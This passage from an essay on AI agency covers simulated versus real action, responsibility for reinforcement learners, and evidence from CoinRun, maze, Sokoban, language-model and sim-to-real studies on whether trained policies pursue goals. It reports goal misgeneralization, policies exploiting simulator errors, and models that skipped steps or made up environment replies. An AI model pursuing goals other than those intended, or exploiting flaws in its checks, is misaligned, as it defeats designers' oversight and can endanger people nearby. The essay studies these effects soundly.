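Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the philosopher David Chalmers for the criteria that separate their environments, but his view of virtual reality sits awkwardly with the idea that simulated actions hardly count. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual reality is a sort of genuine reality, because virtual objects are real digital objects. Others hold that virtual objects are fictions, like the characters in a novel. The dispute also covers virtual worlds that need no headset. In an interview, Futures Podcast's *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, he says that the first virtual world he knew was a text adventure game, and by that standard the computed corridor is a virtual world too.

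In *Reality+*, Chalmers lists five ways in which a thing can be real, which Koch sets out in *Chalmers on virtual reality*. The thing can exist, have causal powers, be independent of anyone's mind, be roughly as people believe it to be, or be a genuine member of its kind. The simulated ward does well on the first four. It exists as data, reaching it triggers a reward that changes the policy, it stays in memory when nobody is watching, and competent engineers know it is simulated. But it isn't a genuine ward, since nobody in it is ill. Chalmers accepts that ordinary virtual objects, such as virtual cars, often fail this last test, but he still considers virtual worlds real.

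Koch replies that plain make-believe passes the first four tests as well. Two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out a scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, and a bystander says that Gandalf has just saved Frodo's life. The two people exist, affect each other and would still be there if the bystander left. No adult is fooled, but Gandalf has not saved anyone.

Chalmers also argues more directly that virtual objects are digital objects, because they have certain causal powers that only digital objects have. Koch points out that the same reasoning would prove that the man in the costume is Gandalf. He suggests that the bystander is making a true claim about the world, namely that the two people are doing what counts as a rescue in the story. "The simulated trolley reached the ward" can be read in the same way, to mean that a program is in a state that its engineers treat as arrival.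 The learning is no less real on this reading, because the state and the reward both exist.

In *Virtual Reality*, a reply to Chalmers, Juul (2019) argues from game design that every virtual object includes only some features of the thing it is modelled on. A virtual calculator calculates, but nobody can use it as a paperweight, spill orange juice on it or change its battery. In a tutorial for a virtual shooting gallery, the button is either pressed or not, and the laser is a straight line from the player's viewpoint that either meets a target or misses, with no photons. A more detailed laser would still leave something out, so Juul calls virtual reality "fictional all the way down". He grants that players really change the underlying state of the game, and therefore describes its objects as half-real. Chalmers answered Juul and other critics in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020), where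 he kept his view and said more about what digital objects are.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest, since both accept that the simulated trolley changes something in a computer. They disagree about whether the thing it reaches should be called a real virtual ward or real data representing a fictional ward, a choice that doesn't affect any patient's treatment.

Juul's point about selection matters more in practice. A simulated trolley can't frighten a child if the simulation doesn't include children. In *Virtual Embodiment*, Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016) proposed that agents could learn the meaning of "bumping into a wall" by repeatedly bumping into virtual walls. They saw an advantage in avoiding immediate damage to the physical world. That is an advantage, but damage is also part of what bumping into a wall involves, so an agent that never causes any learns only part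 of the meaning.

### Tasks that survive the move into a computer

Some things remain what they are when they become digital. Chalmers gives the example of an e-book, which he calls "a genuine book" in Disegno's *Design for the Real World ᵥ*. A virtual car, however, is not a genuine car. Juul reports that Chalmers calls the things that stay the same "organizationally invariant". A calculator is one example, because anything that performs calculations is a calculator, whatever it is made of. Chess is another, but a drive is not, because after an hour in a simulated car the passenger is still at home.

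In some reinforcement-learning tasks, the agent's actions benefit or harm people outside the environment, and in others they don't. Whether they do is a separate question from whether the agent really performed those actions.

| Task | Has the agent really done it? | Does anyone outside gain or lose directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning at go against a copy of itself | Yes | No |
| Winning at go in a tournament against a person | Yes | Yes, the opponent loses |
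| Reaching a high score in an Atari game | Yes | No |
| Repairing a faulty program set as an exercise | Yes | Only if somebody uses the program |
| Making a profit in a simulated market | No | No |
| Delivering supplies to a simulated ward | No | No |
| Driving a simulated passenger to work | No | No |

The second and third columns differ for games. AlphaGo really won the games it played against itself, but nobody was worse off as a result. Its score of E.1 suits those games well enough. In a tournament, the board may be just as digital and the moves the same, but the environment includes an opponent who minds losing. So even when an agent can really perform a task inside a computer, the task's importance to people depends on who else is taking part.

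A single environment can contain both kinds of action. Koch adds a beachside café, where a waiter brings coffee, to Chalmers's example of two people talking in the online world Second Life. He says the conversation is real, but the café and the coffee are fiction. Similarly, if a program playing the receptionist in a virtual hospital wrongly tells a visitor that her father's operation is over, she has been misinformed about her father and may act on it, even though the reception desk is make-believe.

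This makes "simulated" a poor label for a whole system when somebody has to judge its effects. The label works for the two-state corridor because every action in it is of the same kind. In a virtual world with human visitors, an inspector would have to check each action separately.

### Who is responsible when the trolley hits someone

Chan and colleagues argue that attributing agency to a system does not move moral responsibility from people to the system, so calling the hospital trolley an agent would not excuse its engineers. They point out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is an agent. They also think blame should extend beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company culture behind a product. In the hospital, the managers who bought the trolley without asking whether its training had included people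 would share the blame.

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build these systems. Chan and colleagues share the worry but argue against dismissing AI agency, because anyone who thinks that a machine could never have agency will not notice when people hand their own agency over to one.

Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner can truly be responsible, in the sense that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate. His example is an agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes. It might reach the grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where the cheese is. But if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will go to the cheese, so in Sripada's terms it cannot "knowingly and competently" choose the grapes.

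Learning can't change this preference either, because the reward defines what counts as an improvement. The fully trained trolley values "right" at 9 and "left" at 1, and those values came from rewards of 10 and 1, which Q-learning never changes. If the cheese were replaced with something harmful and the grapes with something good, the agent couldn't knowingly and competently do the good thing, and it couldn't learn to want to. Sripada concludes that it wouldn't be responsible for the harm. The argument applies equally to both trolleys because it concerns the reward function, not the surroundings.

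He considers several possible solutions. Making the environment larger and richer would not change the reward function, and adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. A second process that learns which reward function to use would need a fixed standard of its own. A designer could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, but could equally reward it for doing whatever its selfish interests require, and the agent has no say in the choice.

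One suggestion is that agents that start with different aims might converge on the right ones, as Bayesian learners do with beliefs. People who start with different beliefs will come to agree if they see enough evidence, provided that none of them began by treating the truth as impossible. Sripada replies that this comparison pairs the wrong things. Beliefs correspond to the agent's estimates of value, which learning does correct. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard that makes one set of beliefs better than another, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

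These replies are good, but the step from "cannot" to "not responsible" is weak. A thoroughly cruel man who understands what he is doing and never slips cannot be kind, given what he wants, and most people would blame him more for that. Ordinary excuses appeal to ignorance, accident or outside force. Sripada assumes knowledge and competence, which rules out the first two, and nobody is forcing the man.

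Sripada could answer that the man never chose to want cruel things. But his argument would then need the philosopher Galen Strawson's principle that people are responsible for an act only if they are also responsible for the preferences behind it. Sripada presents not needing that principle as an advantage of his argument. The trolley has a simpler excuse, since it represents nothing about people and so cannot know that it is hurting one.

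Sripada's view is also hard to reconcile with that of Chan and colleagues. He thinks it plausible that human beings are reinforcement learners too, though he calls this an open empirical question. If they are, the engineers are no more responsible than the trolley, and nobody has the responsibility that Chan and colleagues assign to people. The hospital could still make the engineers pay, since that would encourage them to prevent the next collision, but it couldn't say that they deserved it.

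### Landslides

Effects alone cannot define agency. A landslide can bury a village, and its effects are direct, physical and irreversible, but it is not an agent in any sense that a regulator could use. (Benthall and Clark note that "agent" comes from a Latin verb meaning "to do", and that in this basic sense anything that does anything is an agent.)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place entities that pursue no goal at GC.0, the lowest level of their scale of goal complexity, and do not count them as agents, however large their effects. Chan and colleagues limit their account to algorithmic systems, which excludes landslides, but a similar case can arise with software. If a faulty backup script wipes a hospital's patient records, its impact is direct because nobody intervened between the script and the loss, but the script was not pursuing a goal.

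Chan and colleagues regard agency as distinct from bugs. But their list has no rule for combining a high score on one characteristic with zeros on the others, and the obvious rules both fail. Give each characteristic a score between 0 and 1, with invented but reasonable values:

| | Underspecification | Directness | Goal-directedness | Planning | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
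| Faulty script | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Simulated trolley | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hospital trolley | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Averaging the scores gives the script a quarter of full agency. Multiplying them gives it none, but also gives none to the simulated trolley, to DQN, or to any other learner that has only acted inside a program.

It works better to count only systems with goals as agents, and to use effects only to rank them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to this. They also require an agent to influence its environment, but influence within a simulation is enough, which is why they rate AlphaGo E.1 rather than E.0. When a goal is required, the script doesn't count as an agent, but both trolleys do, and the hospital trolley ranks above the simulated one because it can hurt someone.

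Under this arrangement, efficacy measures how much an agent's actions matter to other people, and whether something is an agent depends on whether it has a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade goals by their complexity, but this doesn't help establish, first, whether the trolley has the ward as a goal or has only kept a habit of turning right.

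## Do trained policies pursue goals or repeat learned responses?

Suppose the hospital trolley has a camera and a larger network, and the ward was always at the right-hand end of the corridor during training. The trained trolley goes there every time. It may have learned to find the ward, or to reach the right-hand end whatever is there, or only to make certain moves at certain points. Training doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because they all earn the same reward as long as the building doesn't change.

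Changing the building distinguishes a policy that pursues a goal from one that repeats learned responses. This works even if the engineers have frozen the policy, because the trolley's camera still picks up the changes.

| What the trolley has learned | If the ward moves to the left-hand end | If a barrier blocks the usual route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To find the ward | It goes left | It looks for another route |
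| To reach the right-hand end | It goes right | It looks for another route |
| To make fixed moves at fixed points | It goes right | It gets stuck |

The same reasoning applies to simulated and real corridors, but researchers have mostly run such tests in video games and grid worlds.

### "Agent" or "policy"

Some AI-safety researchers prefer to call a trained network a "policy" rather than an "agent", because nobody knows in advance what it has learned and "policy" doesn't suggest any purpose. They would accept "agentic" as a description if someone found that the network, for example, searched several moves ahead for the action that would bring it the most diamonds. The field's use of "agent" is not evidence that trained networks pursue goals, because the term was already common in 1995, before the era of deep learning.

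These researchers also think that several familiar reasons for expecting reinforcement learning to produce goal pursuit are weak: the method works on robots and video games, which look like tasks for something autonomous; it can strengthen behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip; and the policy's present behaviour affects what it learns from next. They give more weight to the evidence that humans and other animals learn by something like reinforcement, since some humans pursue goals. They lean towards the view that reinforcement can combine abilities a network already has into the pursuit of a goal, but they want evidence from the networks themselves.

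There is reason to expect internal goals more often in reinforcement learners than in text predictors. Correcting a text predictor at every word leaves little room for anything that doesn't help with the next word. A reinforcement learner may get only one reward at the end of a long episode, and a general goal could be a convenient way to organise the steps that lead to it. This argument doesn't show that any particular network has an internal goal.

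Replacing "agent" with "policy" also has drawbacks. "Agent" is standard in the textbooks, and a speaker can add that a given agent may be only a set of reactions. "Policy" can confuse people too. In AlphaZero, the "policy network" is one component of a program that also searches through possible moves, so calling the whole program a policy gives two things nearly the same name.

### The coin at the end of the level

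CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

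This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent's abilities carry over to the new levels, but it appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded. A badly written reward can't explain this, because the reward was always for the coin.

The number of coins an agent collects may not show whether it is pursuing them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. It also kept moving to the right after passing the coin.

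More varied training largely fixes this. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the original result, varied the range of positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected them anywhere in the level.

If the agent wasn't after the coin, it might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, so the part of the program that chose actions was moving the agent right rather than toward the wall. But the critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates for positions just before the wall. Its estimates were about the same with or without a coin in view, even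 though the designers had rewarded the coin.

Two other experiments used mazes. In one, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line was in the way). Its training was consistent with either choice, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers meant "line" and not "yellow thing".

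In the other maze, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

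The key-collecting example complicates Butlin's account, which requires sensitivity to instrumental value. The training process had this sensitivity, since it strengthened key-collecting because keys led to chests. But the trained network seems to have learned an attraction to keys themselves. A learning process can therefore respond to an action's usefulness without producing a policy that does so.

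These experiments show clearly that a policy need not pursue the reward that shaped it, but they are weaker evidence that it pursues some other goal. A rule such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain much of the behaviour in CoinRun, and it is hardly more of a goal than a thermostat's rule. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by Orseau's comparison of agents with devices, but they calculated that comparison only in a small grid, because it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. There it worked as intended, giving a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a policy that navigated to the target's old location, and 6.7% to a policy that had memorised one path and moved randomly elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also say that their experiments don't show that a network has learned an internal optimisation process.

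### Redirecting a maze network

A maze is a better test of goals than CoinRun, because reaching a corner of an unfamiliar maze takes more than moving in one direction. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During this network's training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

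Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the walking distance. That would be odd if the network planned a route, because cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. It suggests that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the approach.

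About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the splitting point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

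They then set a single number, out of 32,768, at a chosen spot in one of these channels to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't always work, particularly for places far from the usual path to the top right.

The score for this control is the average probability, per step, of taking the direct route to the chosen square, which is easy to mistake for the chance of completing the whole route. On 13 × 13 mazes it was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven. With a score of 0.647 on a ten-step path, the agent has only a 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, chance of completing it without a wrong turn. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

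Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the channels could equally represent where the cheese is. Telling a hungry man that there is bread in the next room changes where he goes but not what he wants. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues fits this reading. They recorded the difference that cheese made to the network's activity. When they subtracted this difference, the network often behaved as though there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the network seek cheese any more than before. If the difference represented the strength of a desire, adding it should have had some effect.

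Still, the edits show that the network does not just follow a simple set of fixed turns. It uses a location as a target, and it can often reach a new target without further training. It remains unclear how the network works out a route to the target and what makes it choose the corner over the cheese.

### Plans in a network with no planner

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a planned route inside a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure, but it processes each position three times before it moves.

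"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. It looks for plans in a Sokoban-playing network using probes, which are simple programs trained to read one particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one type of probe predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. A second type did the same for the player's own steps. The probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, too few to solve Sokoban themselves, and they predicted far more accurately from the network's activity than from a picture of the board.

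Together, the answers for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles the network started with an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and built a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, the decoded routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

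They then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

| Where they made the edit | Player takes the long route | The same with random edits | Box takes the long route | The same with random edits |
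| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random edits varied a lot between directions, so the smaller gaps should be treated with some caution, but the overall pattern is convincing. The network acts on something like a plan, and changing that plan changes what the network does. This matters for definitions of agency that require an agent to model the consequences of its actions, since a network with no built-in model seems to have developed something that functions as one.

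The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. The edits changed the boxes' routes but not the plans' goal, since the boxes still ended up on the targets. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment. The network they studied most closely had a grid of cells that matched the grid of the board, which made it convenient to store a map.

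### What competence at many goals implies

The Sokoban network has one task. A system that can pursue many different goals in the same environment must know a lot about it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. In the paper, a "world model" is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the probabilities of moving between them never change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent has at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as part of its input, and always does the same thing given the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence, such as "clean the kitchen, then go to the charger", or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number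 of steps in its longest sequence. The last assumption is that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited:

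|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose a trolley on a wet floor moves the way it steers 80% of the time, and that δ is 0.2. If it can handle goals of depth 11, the error is at most √(0.32/8) = 0.2. At depth 101, the limit falls to about 0.06. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the trolley may fail most of the time, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.18, because succeeding at long sequences, even rarely, takes fairly accurate knowledge.

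The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. Suppose the trolley must try the slippery move ten times, returning to the same spot after each try. It can meet its goal either by succeeding at most r times or by succeeding more than r times. If r is 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance, so an optimal trolley pursues that. If r is 8, "at most 8" has a 62% chance, so the trolley switches. The switch at 8 out of 10 shows that the chance of success is close to 80%. More tries give a finer estimate, and an agent that is not quite optimal gives a less precise one. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

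The result does not extend to agents that optimize only for the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Excluding these agents resembles Butlin's requirement that an agent's learning be sensitive to later consequences, although his requirement concerns how a policy came about and the theorem concerns what can be inferred from it.

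They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem implies that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table with a response for every combination of history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions if the responses were good enough. The theorem also doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent, which takes no goal as input and has shown competence at only one thing.

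The model contained in an agent's policy describes the environment in which the agent is competent. If a trolley has learned to reach any room of a simulated hospital with dry floors, its policy contains a model of a hospital with dry floors. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changes to an environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment, because the agent also has to know what causes what.

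### Language models with a goal in the prompt

A language model can take almost any goal as input, so a person can simply tell it what to aim for and see how hard it tries. The difficulty is that a model may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved with full use of its abilities:

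goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly off. The researchers separately test how well the model can estimate the height of a single block, and calculate from this how tall its towers would be if it fully used that ability. In an invented example, random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model would then score 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

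"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

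The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But it measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. If a developer also trained the model to keep its answers short, stopping after one measurement could be successful pursuit of that goal. A score based on coins would likewise miss any other goal the CoinRun agent pursued. All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the method could still be used to test them.

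In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against a habit tied to particular layouts, such as the CoinRun agent's preference for moving right.

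Keys distracted this model too. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Nobody had rewarded the model for collecting keys in these grids, but Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games.

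Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. The map was blurry, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed map. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. That is plausible, but the figure needs a comparison with chance. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them lead towards the goal, so chance alone would make many wrong moves right on a slightly inaccurate map.

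Changing the model's behaviour by editing its layers was harder than in the maze network. Edits to a single layer at the positions where the probes could read the map had no effect. Only edits to all layers at once worked, and only at certain positions in the text. A probe can find information that the model isn't using at that point, so the map is weaker evidence of a goal than the Sokoban plans are.

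### Predicting behaviour from the inside

The most convincing evidence that a trained policy pursues a goal would be a successful prediction. Researchers would identify a goal from the network itself, write down what that goal implies for behavior in environments the network has never encountered, and only then run the tests.

In none of these studies did researchers quite predict, from a network's internal workings, what it would do if its task had a different aim. Mini and colleagues predicted whether a network would choose the cheese or the corner, but they used the layout of the maze and a record of earlier choices. Bush and colleagues could read a network's plan before the network carried it out, and they found plans even in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. But a plan for one puzzle doesn't show what the network would do if the puzzle had a different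 aim.

CoinRun would be a good environment for testing whether examining a network's activity predicts its behavior in new situations better than watching it play. Researchers could train a few dozen networks, some with the coin always at the end of the level and others with different shares of randomly placed coins. One group would examine the networks' activity on ordinary levels without knowing how each had been trained. Another would only watch recordings of the networks playing those levels, where they all run to the end and get the coin. Both groups would then predict what each network would do when the coin moved, when the wall became permeable, and when the only way forward began with a long detour to the left.

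If the inspectors could predict all of this from one short statement, such as "it is trying to reach the coin", and did clearly better than the observers, it would be hard to deny that the network had a goal. If they needed a separate statement for every situation, it would be better to say that the network had habits. If the inspectors failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have used the wrong tools. For example, on 11 × 11 grids, Arghal and colleagues identified 75.7% of the squares with one type of probe and 39.1% with a simpler type, from the same network.

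Inspectors might also examine the wrong part of an agent. Someone who inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the permeable wall, but it did not stop there in any of the 114 trials.

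## Does behaviour learned in simulation carry over to the physical world?

Moving the coin in CoinRun changes one thing about the game, but moving a policy from a simulator into a robot slightly changes almost everything, including the floor, the motors, the camera image and the delay between a command and its effect. If the simulated trolley's policy still delivers supplies when engineers install it in a hospital trolley, the two trolleys seem to differ only in where they act. That would fit Butlin's view that the right kind of learning makes a system an agent in any environment. If the hospital trolley fails, the simulated one may have learned only how its simulator behaves, and people who reserve agency for the real world would have evidence for their view in addition to their definition of agency.

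The result would not persuade Jaeger, who denies that any robot running an algorithm is an agent, however well it performs, because it doesn't produce itself. But he also claims that algorithms can't in general cope with a world where nobody has defined the problems in advance, which implies that they will have trouble outside the simulator.

### Where simulators go wrong

The reality gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's results in the two places:

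performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the expected total discounted reward of policy π in each environment. A trolley that averages 9 in simulation and 6 in the hospital has a performance gap of 3. A small gap does not by itself mean that a policy performs well, because a trolley that never leaves the junction scores 0 in both places and so has a gap of 0.

The reality gap has many sources, and Aljalbout and colleagues go through them in detail. These are some of the main ones:

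| Source | What simulators often assume | What happens to a robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friction and contact | Rigid objects and simple friction | Materials deform, and surfaces switch between sticking and slipping |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed typical size | Errors depend on light, motion and temperature, and persist from one moment to the next |
| Delay | Motors respond instantly and messages always arrive | Motors and electronics lag, and messages arrive late or not at all |
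| Battery | Constant power | Voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors |
| Wear | Parts that never change | Joints loosen and materials tire |
| Events nobody modelled | Nothing else happens | Debris lies on the floor, or a safety system overrides the command |

Physical conditions vary even when people try to keep them the same. In one experiment in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), a machine launched table tennis balls at a robot with the same settings every time, but the balls took noticeably different paths because the balls and the launcher's wheels were imperfect.

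Measurements don't always show what a simulator is wrong about. If a block resists a robot's push more than expected, the block may be heavier than the simulator assumes, or the table may be rougher. A simulator with the wrong weight and the wrong friction could reproduce every recorded push but still get the force needed to lift the block wrong, because that force depends only on the weight.

Training makes the effects of simulator errors worse, because it reinforces any action that earns reward, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if a simulated trolley can't tip over, the agent driving it will learn to take corners at full speed. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies that exploit simulator errors can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

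### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation tries to prevent this by varying the simulator during training. Engineers don't look for the one correct value of friction, mass or delay. They choose a range of values and train the policy to get the best average result across it:

maximise over π: E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p

Here ξ is one set of physics settings, p is how often each set comes up, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected total reward under those settings.

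Suppose there are five equally likely values for the friction of a hospital floor. Policy A relies on one of them, policy B is cautious everywhere, and policy C works on every floor but the most slippery:

| Policy | Scores at the five friction values | Average | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 10, 10, 10, 10, 0 | 8 | 0 |

Under domain randomisation, B scores higher than A, even though A would do better in a hospital with the first kind of floor. But C scores higher than both, and it would deliver nothing in a hospital with the most slippery floor. An engineer who cares about the worst case has to train for it explicitly, for instance by using the hardest settings more often. If the real floor is more slippery than all five, a high average across them doesn't guarantee any level of performance.

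A policy that can detect the friction could beat all three. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which part of the network estimates the current physical conditions from what has just happened, and the policy adjusts to them. A trolley using this method could slip at one corner and brake earlier at the next. It would adapt in Kenton and colleagues' sense even though its weights stayed frozen.

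### A drone on a real track

The best-known success in transferring behaviour from simulation to the physical world is a racing drone called Swift. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its races against three human champions, each over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including most of its races against each pilot, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second.

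Kaufmann and colleagues first trained Swift's policy entirely in simulation, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation. They then flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds and recorded where the simulator's predictions were wrong. They added these errors to the simulator and continued training the policy in it.

Swift needed more than 50 seconds of real-world data. Kaufmann and colleagues had already used real flight data, some of it from the same track, to fit their model of the air's effects on the drone. They also took the simulated flight controller's settings from the real controller's logs. During the races, Swift used only its own sensors and computer.

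Swift also did not use randomised physics. In separate simulated tests, Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with three other methods, one of which used domain randomisation. When the test simulator had more realistic aerodynamics or noisier perception than the training simulator, only Swift's method finished a lap. The comparison favours Swift, because only Swift had real data. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the other methods the same model of perception errors, they got further round the track but still didn't complete it reliably. For a drone flying at the limit of its speed, a small amount of good real-world data seems to have helped more than training on a wide range of guessed conditions.

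The losses show how narrow the skill was. Swift's ability to fly one course very fast transferred to the physical world, but only under familiar conditions. Of its ten defeats, four came from collisions with the opponent, which Swift could not detect, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower. The human pilots could carry on after a crash if their drone still flew, but Swift had no training in recovering from one. A change in the lighting could also have made its perception system fail.

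### Table tennis against professionals

Table tennis is harder to simulate than a fixed course, because an opponent chooses where the ball goes and how it spins. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that Ace, a robot arm built by Sony AI, beat elite players in three out of five matches but lost both its matches against professionals. *Nature* published the results in April 2026.

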